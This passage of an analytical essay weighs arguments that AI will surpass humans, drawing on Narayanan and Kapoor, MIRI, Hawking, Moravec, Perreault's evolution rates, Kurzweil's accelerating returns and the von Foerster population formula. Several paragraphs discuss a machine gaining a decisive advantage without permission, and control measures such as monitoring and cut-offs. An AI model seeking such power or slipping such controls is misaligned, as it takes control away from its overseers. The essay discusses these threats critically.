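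Forecasts can still improve a lot before they reach their limit. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) reports that, through September 6 of the 2026 season, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30 percent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

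An extra day of hurricane warning is valuable, and it came from using data better rather than from a breakthrough in measuring the atmosphere. But a warning doesn't move the hurricane, so its value depends on roads, shelters and whether people believe it. Still, chaos limits prediction more than it limits power in general, because people who can't predict where a storm will be in two months can still build stronger roofs.

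### People with tools

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we should ask how much power AI will have rather than how intelligent it will become. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI one more such technology, and they see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than people acting with its help.

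Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing, but they disagree with people who fear superintelligence about whether capability must lead to power. Those people tend to think that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to align its goals with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what a system can do. Operators can give it access only to what it needs, monitor its behavior and install automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous machinery.

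Their argument depends partly on humans already performing close to the best possible level at many important tasks. They concede that AI far outperforms us at chess, where calculation speed matters so much that a human partner can hardly improve on the machine's advice. But they think few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They add that in many tests of persuasion, subjects who are persuaded lose nothing, or at most a £20 bonus, so the results are weak evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

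The AI Futures Project, a group that expects superintelligence within about a decade, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). It agrees that some errors are unavoidable but sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. In forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better than earlier experts, and later methods of combining many people's forecasts did better still. Anyone who had called the best performance of 1980 the limit would have been wrong. Evolution on the African savanna didn't select people for predicting elections, so it would be a surprising coincidence if they were as good at it as anything could be.

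Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that this criticism misses their point because they don't think biology determines human ability. Better data, training and tools improve human forecasts, and AI is one of those tools. They claim only that vast amounts of computation help in chess but not in forecasting.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since published evidence on forecasting in a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One of the systems, Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions aren't difficult geopolitical ones. One was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the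 World Cup.

Parity is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't pull clearly ahead of humans. It also makes that prediction easier to test, since we can now see whether the systems stop near the human level or keep improving. The room for improvement probably varies by question. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports results, which depend heavily on chance, with questions about the economic effects of AI, where someone who understood both technology and economics well enough might know almost everything relevant.

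The comparison with "people acting with the help of AI" becomes less informative about the people as AI contributes more. Someone who enters a chess engine's moves without understanding them will beat the world champion, but we wouldn't credit that person with the intelligence. The player still has power over the engine, though, because the player can switch it off. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger about power than about intelligence.

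### Power that people hand over

Most powerful people didn't gain their power by outwitting everyone. Patel observes that physicists don't run the world, and that a president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate. This kind of power depends on authority and trust, which a machine can't gain just by solving harder problems.

It also means that a machine could become powerful without being especially intelligent, if people gave it control of something important. Luuk's account includes this possibility, alongside power from new discoveries and power from existing know-how. An automatic system with authority to launch missiles would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else.

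MIRI believes that a sufficiently intelligent machine could gain a decisive advantage without anyone's permission, though it calls this the most uncertain of its four claims. It notes that the side with better technology has often dominated in conflicts between human groups, and that a machine that did science faster than we can might gain such a lead. This history is better evidence that technology confers power than that intelligence does, since the winners had no better brains than the losers. It applies to AI only if the machine could turn its ideas into working technology before anyone intervened, which would depend on Amodei's five factors.

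Researchers disagree about how much control people will hand over to AI. The AI Futures Project expects the boldest users, especially AI companies, governments and armed forces, to set the pace. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. For example, most American doctors reported using AI in 2024, but only about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

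People can ask an AI for advice without giving up control, but they may gradually lose that control. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves doubt that requiring a person to approve every action would usually work, because the person may end up approving everything without thinking or lose business to competitors who skip the check.

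## Whether technology improves faster than biology evolves

According to the relative-speed version of the argument, machines will overtake us because they improve faster than human biology does. This version doesn't depend on how much power intelligence brings. Hardly anyone disputes the difference in speed, but most of the figures people quote for it come from poor comparisons, and the slowness of evolution adds very little support for the conclusion.

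### Hawking and Moravec

In a December 2014 interview reported in the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that computers double their speed and memory every 18 months, while humans are "limited by slow biological evolution". He added that genetic engineering could improve people, but that nobody would see the benefits for about 18 years. At that rate, computers would double 12 times in those 18 years, making their speed and memory about 4,000 times as great.

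Hawking gave a different reason in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, where he predicted that a full AI would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate". This self-improvement argument is easy to confuse with the one he gave the Financial Times, but the doublings he described there are the work of human engineers and don't require a machine that redesigns itself.

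Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had made the same comparison twenty years earlier. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he imagined machines free from "the slow pace of human learning and even slower biological evolution". He later wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robots were on a path that roughly repeats the evolution of human intelligence, but 10 million times faster, and he expected them to surpass us well before 2050.

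In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) explained that he matched the largest nervous systems of each era with the memory of common large computers, counting one bit for each neuron.

| Neurons or bits | Animals | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred | 570 million years ago (wormlike animals) | 1940 |
| 100,000 | 470 million years ago (first fish) | 1955 |
| A few million | 370 million years ago (amphibians) | 1965 |
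| Several billion | under 65 million years ago (early primates) | 1995 |
| Tens of billions | 30 million years ago (apes) | 2000 |
| 100 billion | now (humans) | 2005 (his forecast) |

Animals took 570 million years to make this progress and computers took about 65 years, so computers progressed nearly nine million times as fast. Moravec rounded this to a hundred million years of evolution for every decade of computing.

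The match is looser than the table suggests. By Moravec's figures, large dinosaurs already had several billion neurons, so the record for the largest nervous system barely rose in the more than a hundred million years before apes appeared. He conceded that equating a bit with a neuron is arbitrary, but pointed out that a different ratio wouldn't change the relative speed. Many laptops now have more than 100 billion bits of working memory, but that alone doesn't make them intelligent.

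In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) claimed that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He needed this claim to get from memory to intelligence, and he also used it to explain AI's slow progress before 1990. Laboratories had moved from supercomputers to ever cheaper machines, so a typical robot researcher's computer stayed at about a million instructions per second for decades, even as the price of computing fell.

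Hans Moravec's own forecasts are evidence against a close link between computing speed and what robots can do. He thought that by about 2010, robots with lizardlike minds, running at 5 billion instructions per second, would do almost any simple chore. Ordinary desktop computers were well past that speed by 2010, but no such robots were on sale.

Hawking's critics mostly did not dispute that technology improves faster than biology evolves. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, told the BBC that people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, was also less pessimistic, according to Ingram, who wrote the college's notice about the interview.

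Mark Bishop, who works on AI at Goldsmiths, University of London, gave a longer reply in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He argues that computers will never have all of a human's mental abilities, relying on Searle's Chinese room, Penrose's argument about mathematical insight, and his own argument about consciousness. The last argument is that any physical object passes through a series of states, and for a limited period one can match those states to the steps of a running program. So if running the right program were enough to produce experience, a cup of tea would have experiences too. Bishop finds that absurd and concludes that no program is conscious. But a machine could outperform us without being conscious or understanding anything in Searle's sense.

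Bishop borrowed a more relevant comparison from Dreyfus. A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little closer to the moon, but it will never get there by climbing trees. Bishop can therefore accept that AI is making progress, even fast progress, and deny that the progress leads to human-level intelligence. This is the right kind of objection to an argument from speed, but to make it work, Bishop has to say what AI can't reach this way. One of his answers was mathematical insight, but in 2026 AI systems settled several problems that had defeated mathematicians.

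### Why evolution is slow

Mutations arise by chance, whether or not they would help, and natural selection can only keep or discard them. Engineers, by contrast, can change the part they think is at fault. They can also take ideas from rivals, strangers or books, while animals get practically all their genes from their parents. Each new human generation also takes 20 to 30 years.

Suppose one in a million copies of a gene has a mutation that leaves 1 percent more copies in each generation than the ordinary version does. The mutation needs about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years, to make up half of all copies. A better way of training neural networks can reach every laboratory within days of its publication.

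These differences show why technology can change faster, but it often doesn't. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, the archaeologist Perreault (2012) notes that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, and that hunter-gatherers in northern Asia kept one kind of small stone tool for more than three thousand. People tend to conform, and groups often punish those who break with custom. Meanwhile, the bodies of Darwin's finches on the Galápagos Islands change measurably from year to year. Researchers had assumed that culture evolves faster than biology, and Perreault set out to measure whether it does.

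### Spear points, pipe stems and finches

Perreault collected 573 rates of change in human artifacts from the archaeological literature, including changes in the width of stone points, the thickness of cooking pots, the bore of clay pipes and the length of longhouses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals, excluding rates observed in laboratories or in places disturbed by people.

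He expressed every rate in darwins. If a measurement changes from x₁ to x₂ over Δt million years, its rate is

|ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

so one darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a million years. Because the formula uses logarithms, it treats a mouse that grows by a tenth and an elephant that grows by a tenth alike.

The artifacts averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187. These averages are misleading because a measured rate depends heavily on the time between measurements. Suppose spear points get 2 percent wider one year, narrower the next, and so on. Over a single year, the rate is about 20,000 darwins. If the points are 2 percent wider after a thousand years than at the start, the rate over the whole period is only 20. Most traits behave somewhat like this, since changes reverse and bodies stay near a size that works.

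Perreault therefore plotted the logarithm of each rate against the logarithm of its interval, fitted one line to the artifacts and another to the animals, and compared the two lines at the same interval. His model also accounted for some studies contributing far more rates than others.

| Interval | Animal bodies | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| About one month | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 76,104 darwins (1% change) |
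| One year | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6%) | 349 darwins (42%) |

Artifacts changed about one and a half times as fast as animals over a year and almost six times as fast over a thousand years. The animals with the fastest short-term rates live only months, so Perreault also calculated the change per generation, counting 20 years for humans and leaving out the fossils. On that measure, artifacts changed faster than animals over every interval.

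The true difference may be larger than Perreault measured. When objects change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether a people changed its habits or another people replaced it, so Perreault's sample probably misses some of the fastest cultural change. Some of the quick changes in animals may also come from growing up in different conditions rather than from genetic change.

Perreault's correction also matters for claims about acceleration. Archaeologists tend to measure recent objects over shorter intervals, and measured rates of change are higher over shorter intervals. Perreault found that this explains at least part of the impression that technological change has accelerated.

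A sixfold difference is far smaller than Moravec's ten million, mainly because the two men measured different things. Moravec tracked a capacity that engineers were trying to increase. Perreault's traits are all sizes, and the formula ignores whether they grew or shrank. A wider spear point isn't necessarily a better one. Measuring only the width of laptops would likewise suggest that computing has hardly changed since the 1990s. Perreault leaves open whether his results extend to the performance of information technology.

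A later study by Leroi, a professor at Imperial College London, and his colleagues shows that the result depends heavily on what researchers measure. According to Inside Science, they tracked the musical content of pop songs, the topics of novels and scientific articles, and the body size of cars, and found that these changed at about the same speed as most of the dozen comparison animals. Many short-term changes later reversed. But biologists had studied those animals in the hope of seeing evolution within decades, as Scientific American notes, so the study compared ordinary culture with unusually fast biology. It also provides little evidence of how fast technology improves at what it is designed to do.

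### Human brains and test scores

The growth of the human brain was one of the faster long-term changes in evolution. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, our ancestors' skulls held about 450 cubic centimeters three million years ago, compared with roughly 1,350 to 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals.

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined 14 earlier studies covering 233 fossils and found that brain size grew at an average rate of 0.416 darwins over 3.19 million years. When he grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, he found little change until 2 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, little change until 0.7 million, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase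 has emerged from within-species encephalization*, accounted for body size and ancestry and found a smoother pattern, in which brains grew within each species and grew faster in later ones. They think this fits a feedback between brains and culture, so biological evolution may also have accelerated.

Gingerich also estimated that brain size shifts by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next. That is about 1.5 percent of brain size and more than a thousand times the long-term rate. If every shift had been upward, brains would have tripled in 72 generations, or about 1,800 years. No population could sustain that pace for long without running short of useful variation or food, but the figure shows that evolution was slow mainly because it kept changing direction.

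Human brains have become slightly smaller. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* places the decrease within the last 10,000 years, when people took up farming, writing and science. Brain volume is evidently a poor guide to what humans can do.

Genes linked to test scores are a more direct measure, though hard to interpret. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* reports that natural selection favored gene variants that are associated today with more schooling and higher intelligence test scores. It found no such signal for brain volume. The paper also cautions that nobody went to school or took tests for most of the period studied. Many of the same variants are linked to a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on something unrelated to thinking. In Iceland over the last century, selection acted against the variants associated with more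 schooling.

*Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* uses polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many gene variants to predict a trait, to measure genetic change in recent decades. Among 409,629 people in Britain, several of the 33 scores rose or fell by about 5 percent of a standard deviation over 30 years of births. Some of this small shift may come from emigration or from who volunteered for the study.

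IQ test scores have changed far more than the polygenic scores. They rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men. Over 30 years that is nine points, or 60 percent of a standard deviation. This is twelve times the shift in the polygenic scores, and the real ratio is higher, because polygenic scores predict only part of the differences between people. Researchers have suggested many causes, including better schooling, better nutrition and familiarity with tests. The rise was much too fast for natural selection to explain. Scores have since fallen in several countries, including seven in Europe.

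### Comparing brains with computing in darwins

Measuring rates of change in darwins easily produces an impressive number. If the brain tripled in size in 2.5 million years, it changed at ln 3 / 2.5, or about 0.44 darwins. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) spreads the tripling over four million years, which gives 0.27 darwins. If the computation used to train the largest AI models grows 4.5-fold a year, its rate is ln 4.5 / 0.000001, or about 1.5 million darwins. Computing then seems to change more than three million times as fast as the brain.

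But the brain's rate is an average over millions of years, and the computing rate comes from a single year. Growth of 4.5-fold a year couldn't continue for a million years, because after about 125 years computation would have multiplied by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, around 10^80. The fair comparison is with biological change over one year. On Perreault's line, animal bodies typically change at 14,707 darwins over that interval, so the ratio falls from three million to about a hundred. The smaller ratio doesn't measure progress either, since most of the yearly change in animals doesn't accumulate. Still, we can't learn much from a ratio that shrinks by a factor of more than 30,000 when the interval changes.

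The comparison also pairs an input, computation, with an organ, the brain. Models use computation as brains use food, and more computation doesn't bring a proportional increase in intelligence. If each tenfold increase in computation brought the same gain on some test, exponential growth in computation would produce only linear progress on that test.

A better comparison measures people and machines on the same scale over time. On ARC-AGI-3, which scores models against human players, the best result in the standard setup rose from 0.43 percent in May 2026 to 79 percent in November. Human biology does not change noticeably in six months. The example makes machine progress look faster than it is, because the designers of a new test look for tasks that current models fail, and the easiest gains come first. But it compares the performance of both over the same period, and it supports the point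 Hawking and Moravec were trying to make much better than doubling times do.

### If the human level stands still

Machines improve faster than human biology by any reasonable measure of performance, but this doesn't mean they will overtake humans. Suppose humans stay at 100 on some scale while machines start at 40 and gain 20 points in the first decade, 10 in the second, 5 in the third, and so on. The machines improve faster than the humans in every decade but never get past 80.

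Let H₀ and M₀ be the starting levels of humans and machines, and let h(t) and m(t) be the speeds at which they improve. Machines overtake humans when the ground they have gained exceeds the original gap:

∫ (m(t) − h(t)) dt > H₀ − M₀

Being faster makes the left side grow, but it has to grow *enough*.

Human evolution makes little difference to this condition. At Gingerich's long-term rate, the brain grows by 0.04 percent, or about half a cubic centimeter, in a thousand years. In the example that introduced the relative-speed argument, machines took just over 90 years to catch up, and human evolution accounted for only about a month of that.

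So for practical purposes the human level is fixed, as in the any-progress version of the argument, and machines will pass it if their progress lasts and doesn't level off below it. Few people hope that natural selection will keep humans ahead, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether machines keep improving.

Technology has leveled off before. In the model of Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, a population of N people makes basic inventions at a rate of pN per period, where p is each person's chance of making one. It forgets each invention with probability q/N, since a larger population is less likely to lose a skill. The number of inventions stops growing when gains and losses balance, at

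N²·p/q

Twice as many people can therefore keep four times as many basic inventions, but the number is still limited. Only a rare innovation that changes N or q, as farming or writing might, raises the limit and leads to a burst of new tools. Progress looks smooth when such innovations come in quick succession. Otherwise the number of tools stays level for long periods, and it falls when the population loses one of these innovations. Kolodny and colleagues wanted to explain why stone tools stayed much the same for long periods and then changed suddenly, without assuming that brains had changed first.

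AI developers are unlikely to stall because of lost knowledge, since files are easy to copy and keep. They could stall if they ran short of money, data or ideas, and then wait years for an innovation that let them resume progress. Machines could still eventually surpass us after a temporary plateau, but any date calculated from doubling times, including Moravec's, could be wrong.

### If humans improve too

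Genetic engineering, as well as natural selection, might raise the level of human intelligence that AI would have to surpass. Hawking took this possibility seriously enough to estimate how long it would take. Suppose, very generously, that parents could add ten IQ points in each generation by choosing or editing their children's genes. At 25 years per generation, the average would rise by 40 points in a century, to a level that about one person in 260 reaches today. That would be a bigger change than any that evolution has produced in humans in ten thousand years.

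Whether enhancing human intelligence would matter depends on when machines reach the human level. A child born with the first such improvements in 2030 would start research around 2055, after Moravec's date for robots that surpass us and Kurzweil's for the singularity. If human-level AI takes two centuries, several enhanced generations could come first. More intelligent people would presumably also be better at building intelligent machines, so enhancement would both raise the level that machines must reach to surpass humans and speed up their development.

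Education and tools improve human abilities faster than genetic evolution does. At the presentation in 2014, Hawking showed that his new software let him speak and write twice as fast as before, with no change to his genome. When he said that humans were limited by biological evolution, he was comparing machines with the slowest-changing part of human ability. What people can do has grown mostly through knowledge, institutions and equipment, so the right comparison is between machines and human civilization, which improves at the speed of technology because technology is part of it.

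This changes the comparison to one between machines working alone and people working with machines. Bishop argues that a person working with any future AI will be more powerful than that AI by itself, because of a difference between a human mind and a computation that he calls the "humanity gap".

A person working with a machine can be sure of doing at least as well as the machine alone only if the person knows which decisions to hand over and time doesn't matter. When time does matter, the person can slow the work down. If a person does a tenth of the work at human speed, then by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast machine can make the pair only ten times as fast as the person alone. A machine working alone has no such limit, so the pair stays ahead only if the person's contribution is worth the delay. In chess, human partners once contributed enough to be worth it, but now they contribute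 almost nothing.

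## Whether technological progress accelerates by a general law

Machines that improve faster than humans will overtake us only if they keep improving for long enough. If Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is true, they will, because progress will keep speeding up even when a particular technology reaches its limits. The law could also be used to predict when machines will overtake us.

### How the law works

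In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) applies the law to biological evolution and to technology, which he regards as a continuation of that evolution. The law has three parts.

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, and the next stage uses them. Engineers, for example, design new computers on the ones they already have. Progress therefore speeds up exponentially.
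2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. This adds a second level of growth, so that the growth rate itself rises.
3. Any one method, or "paradigm", eventually exhausts its potential. A new paradigm then takes over and growth continues.

His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 could buy for 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

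The 49 machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. In the 1970s Gordon Moore of Intel put its doubling time at two years.

In a 2007 study of a century and a half of computing, the Yale economist William Nordhaus found instead that the trend broke sharply around the Second World War. A shift from slow to fast growth also bends the curve upward, but it gives no reason to expect each doubling to come sooner than the last.

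### The equations

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, puts the first two parts of the law into equations. V is computing speed per dollar and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. As in the simplest model of Vinge's singularity, speed is proportional to knowledge and knowledge grows in proportion to speed, which gives exponential growth:

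V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources people devote to computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially too, as c₃·e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

W = W₀·exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t))

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. The growth rate doubles whenever N doubles, so in this model the acceleration comes entirely from rising spending. That can't go on for long. Kurzweil put spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, when the world economy produced a little under 50 trillion. Spending could therefore grow about fiftyfold before it equaled the output of the world economy, and after that only as fast as the economy.

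The 2001 essay contains a mistake that the appendix corrects. Its formula raises a constant to a power proportional to t and then raises the result to another such power, which puts t² in the exponent. The growth rate would then rise linearly rather than exponentially.

In the appendix, Kurzweil also considers hyperbolic growth, but rejects it because matter and energy seem to be finite and because he thinks a double exponential fits the data. He is therefore using "singularity" loosely, since double exponential growth does not become infinite in a finite time.

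### Checking the arithmetic

Kurzweil's best-known figures measure progress in years at the pace of 2000. Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, and that the first 100 of them will take only 25 calendar years. If the rate rises smoothly, the progress made in T years is

∫₀ᵀ 2^(t/10) dt = (10/ln 2)·(2^(T/10) − 1)

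| | Smooth doubling every ten years | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in the 21st century | 14,800 years | 20,000 years |
| Calendar time for 100 years of progress | 30 years | 25 years |
| Progress in the 20th century | 14 years | 25 years |

One can reproduce his first two figures by applying each decade's final rate of progress to the whole decade. The first decade then brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25 years. Ten decades bring 20,460 years of progress.

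Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is itself accelerating, which would raise the totals and make his figures inconsistent. For 25 years to bring 100 years of progress, the rate would have to double about every 7.4 years. If it kept doubling at least that often, the century would bring more than 120,000 years of progress, six times what he claims.

These errors don't matter much to his case, since 14,800 years of progress in a century would still be astonishing. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress.

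### Choosing the milestones

Besides computers, Kurzweil relies on a timeline of milestones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Sharp-edged tools, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by the year 1000 a major change took only a century or two, and the World Wide Web spread within a few years.

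Putting events such as the Cambrian explosion and the invention of the Web on one curve means treating them as steps of similar size, and it is hard to say in what sense they are. Using a measurable quantity instead doesn't necessarily help. A quantity that doubles every two years, as hardware capacity has under Moore's law, grows 33 million-fold in fifty years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) asks what notion of intelligence could make machines 33 million times more intelligent after such a period.

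The selection of milestones also creates some of the apparent acceleration, because people know more about recent events and list more of them. Someone writing a family history may give a great-grandfather one line, a parent a page and their own life a chapter, even though all three lives were equally eventful.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil plotted the age of each milestone against the time until the next one, on logarithmic scales, and got roughly a straight line. But the next milestone has to fall before the present, so the gap can never be longer than the milestone's age. Suppose an author picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000 and so on. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000 and 9,000 years, and they make a perfect line whatever the events are. An author who chose events the same way in 1700 would have found progress accelerating toward a climax in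 1700.

Kurzweil replied by combining 15 lists by other people and institutions, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which all showed the same pattern. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't remove the bias toward recent events, because all the compilers were looking back from about the same date.

Counting differently can even reverse the result. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner divided the number of major innovations in a published chronology by world population and found that innovation per person peaked in 1873. His chronology has its own biases, and dividing by population measures something different from what Kurzweil measured, but neither of them has a natural unit for counting innovation.

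The evidence for the law is stronger in information technology, where progress can be measured in units. In a talk published by the online magazine Edge, Kurzweil recalled that when the Human Genome Project began, people calculated that it would take thousands of years at the existing speed. But the speed doubled every year, and researchers did most of the work in the final year. The cost of sequencing a human genome then fell from about $100 million in 2001 to little more than $1,000 by the mid-2010s, and fell more slowly after that.

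Progress in other technologies stopped accelerating long ago. Passenger aircraft went from nothing to the supersonic Concorde in the first three-quarters of the twentieth century. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and today's airliners fly about as fast as those of 1960. So a general law of technological acceleration has to allow for many exceptions, and Kurzweil would need a reason to think that AI won't be one of them.

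### S-curves and new paradigms

A common objection is that growth of this kind always levels off. In Kurzweil's own example, rabbits that reach a new continent multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. In 2002 Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to a list of historical milestones. Both matched the past, but the exponential predicted further milestones within years, at ever shorter intervals, while the S-curve predicted milestones decades apart, with the gaps getting longer. Modis preferred the S-curve and thought the rate of change was near its peak.

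Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows an S-curve, but he claims that the next paradigm takes over as the old one flattens, so that the chain of S-curves forms a continuing exponential. He adds that an evolutionary process doesn't run out of resources as a growing rabbit population does, because its main resources are the methods it has already developed and the variety of its surroundings.

The shift from vacuum tubes to transistors suggests how one computing paradigm replaces another. Kurzweil says engineers kept shrinking the tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then transistors were already used in radios, so a replacement was available. He also argues that the pressure to find the next paradigm grows as the end of the current one becomes foreseeable.

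This makes the next handover more likely without guaranteeing it. If we knew only that computing had been through four handovers and all had succeeded, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, would put the chance of a fifth success at five in six and the chance that the next five would all succeed at one in two. Even these estimates may be too high, because Kurzweil chose computing partly for its unbroken record. Engineers also looked for a successor to supersonic airliners, but airlines flew more slowly when supersonic travel ended.

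### The population formula after its doomsday

The population formula of von Foerster and his colleagues tests this kind of extrapolation better than any list of milestones, because people are easy to count. Their formula was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is world population and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
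|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| July 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

The last actual figure is the United Nations projection given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). For more than thirty years the formula's error was on the low side. Umpleby, a systems scientist who followed the forecast for decades, published a paper in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". It was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*

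But the growth rate had peaked long before that, at 2.28 percent a year in 1963, according to Statistics Times' *world population* (2025). That was three years after the formula appeared. The formula required the growth rate to keep rising, and by the mid-1970s the actual rate had fallen below it. Because growth had previously outpaced the formula, the total population stayed above the predicted figure for another two decades.

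Global Issues' *Planet Earth's Increasing Population of 8 Billion* (2026) reports that population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two, and 47 years to grow from two billion to four, which it reached in 1974. It reached eight billion in November 2022, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), so the latest doubling took 48 years, when under the formula it should have taken about 23.

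The world's population may never double again. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. In a study reported by the Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague expect a peak of only 9 billion, in 2056. They think worldwide fertility may fall below the replacement level for the first time in 2026, the year for which the formula gave an infinite population.

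The 1960 paper calculated its margin of error on the assumption that its equation had the right form. *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the population figures reasonably well. The 1960 formula also fails for the distant past, since it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

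Von Foerster may have meant his "doomsday" equation to fail. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, remembers discussing von Foerster's paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha takes its larger point to be that past data are a poor guide to systems that regulate themselves. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* holds nearly the opposite view, that "rigorous and sufficiently simple macrolaws" can describe social evolution. The formula's long success is evidence for this view, but such a law would also have to predict when it will stop holding.

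### Economic growth over thousands of years

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the population curve in 1993. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and that everyone can use it. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and technology improves twice as fast. He also assumed, as Thomas Malthus believed, that better technology increases the population rather than raising income per person. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which makes the curve hyperbolic.

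Kremer found that this relationship held for most of the last million years, as far as anyone can estimate. He also used a natural experiment that began about 12,000 years ago, when the ice sheets melted and rising seas cut several populations off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have advanced the most. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had about 5 people per square kilometer, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, off Tasmania, the inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier.

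The ranking fits Kremer's model, but there were only a handful of regions, and Eurasia also had most of the animals and many of the crops that are easiest to domesticate. The model also explains why growth stopped following the curve. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, so new ideas no longer lead to more people who can have ideas.

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of jumps rather than Kremer's smooth curve. In his account, the world economy grew at a steady rate within each of three periods, doubling about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Growth became almost 280 times as fast with the change to farming, and 60 times as fast again with the change to industry. If a third change sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy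 would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson thinks machine intelligence is the most likely cause of such a change. His projection is based on only two earlier changes.

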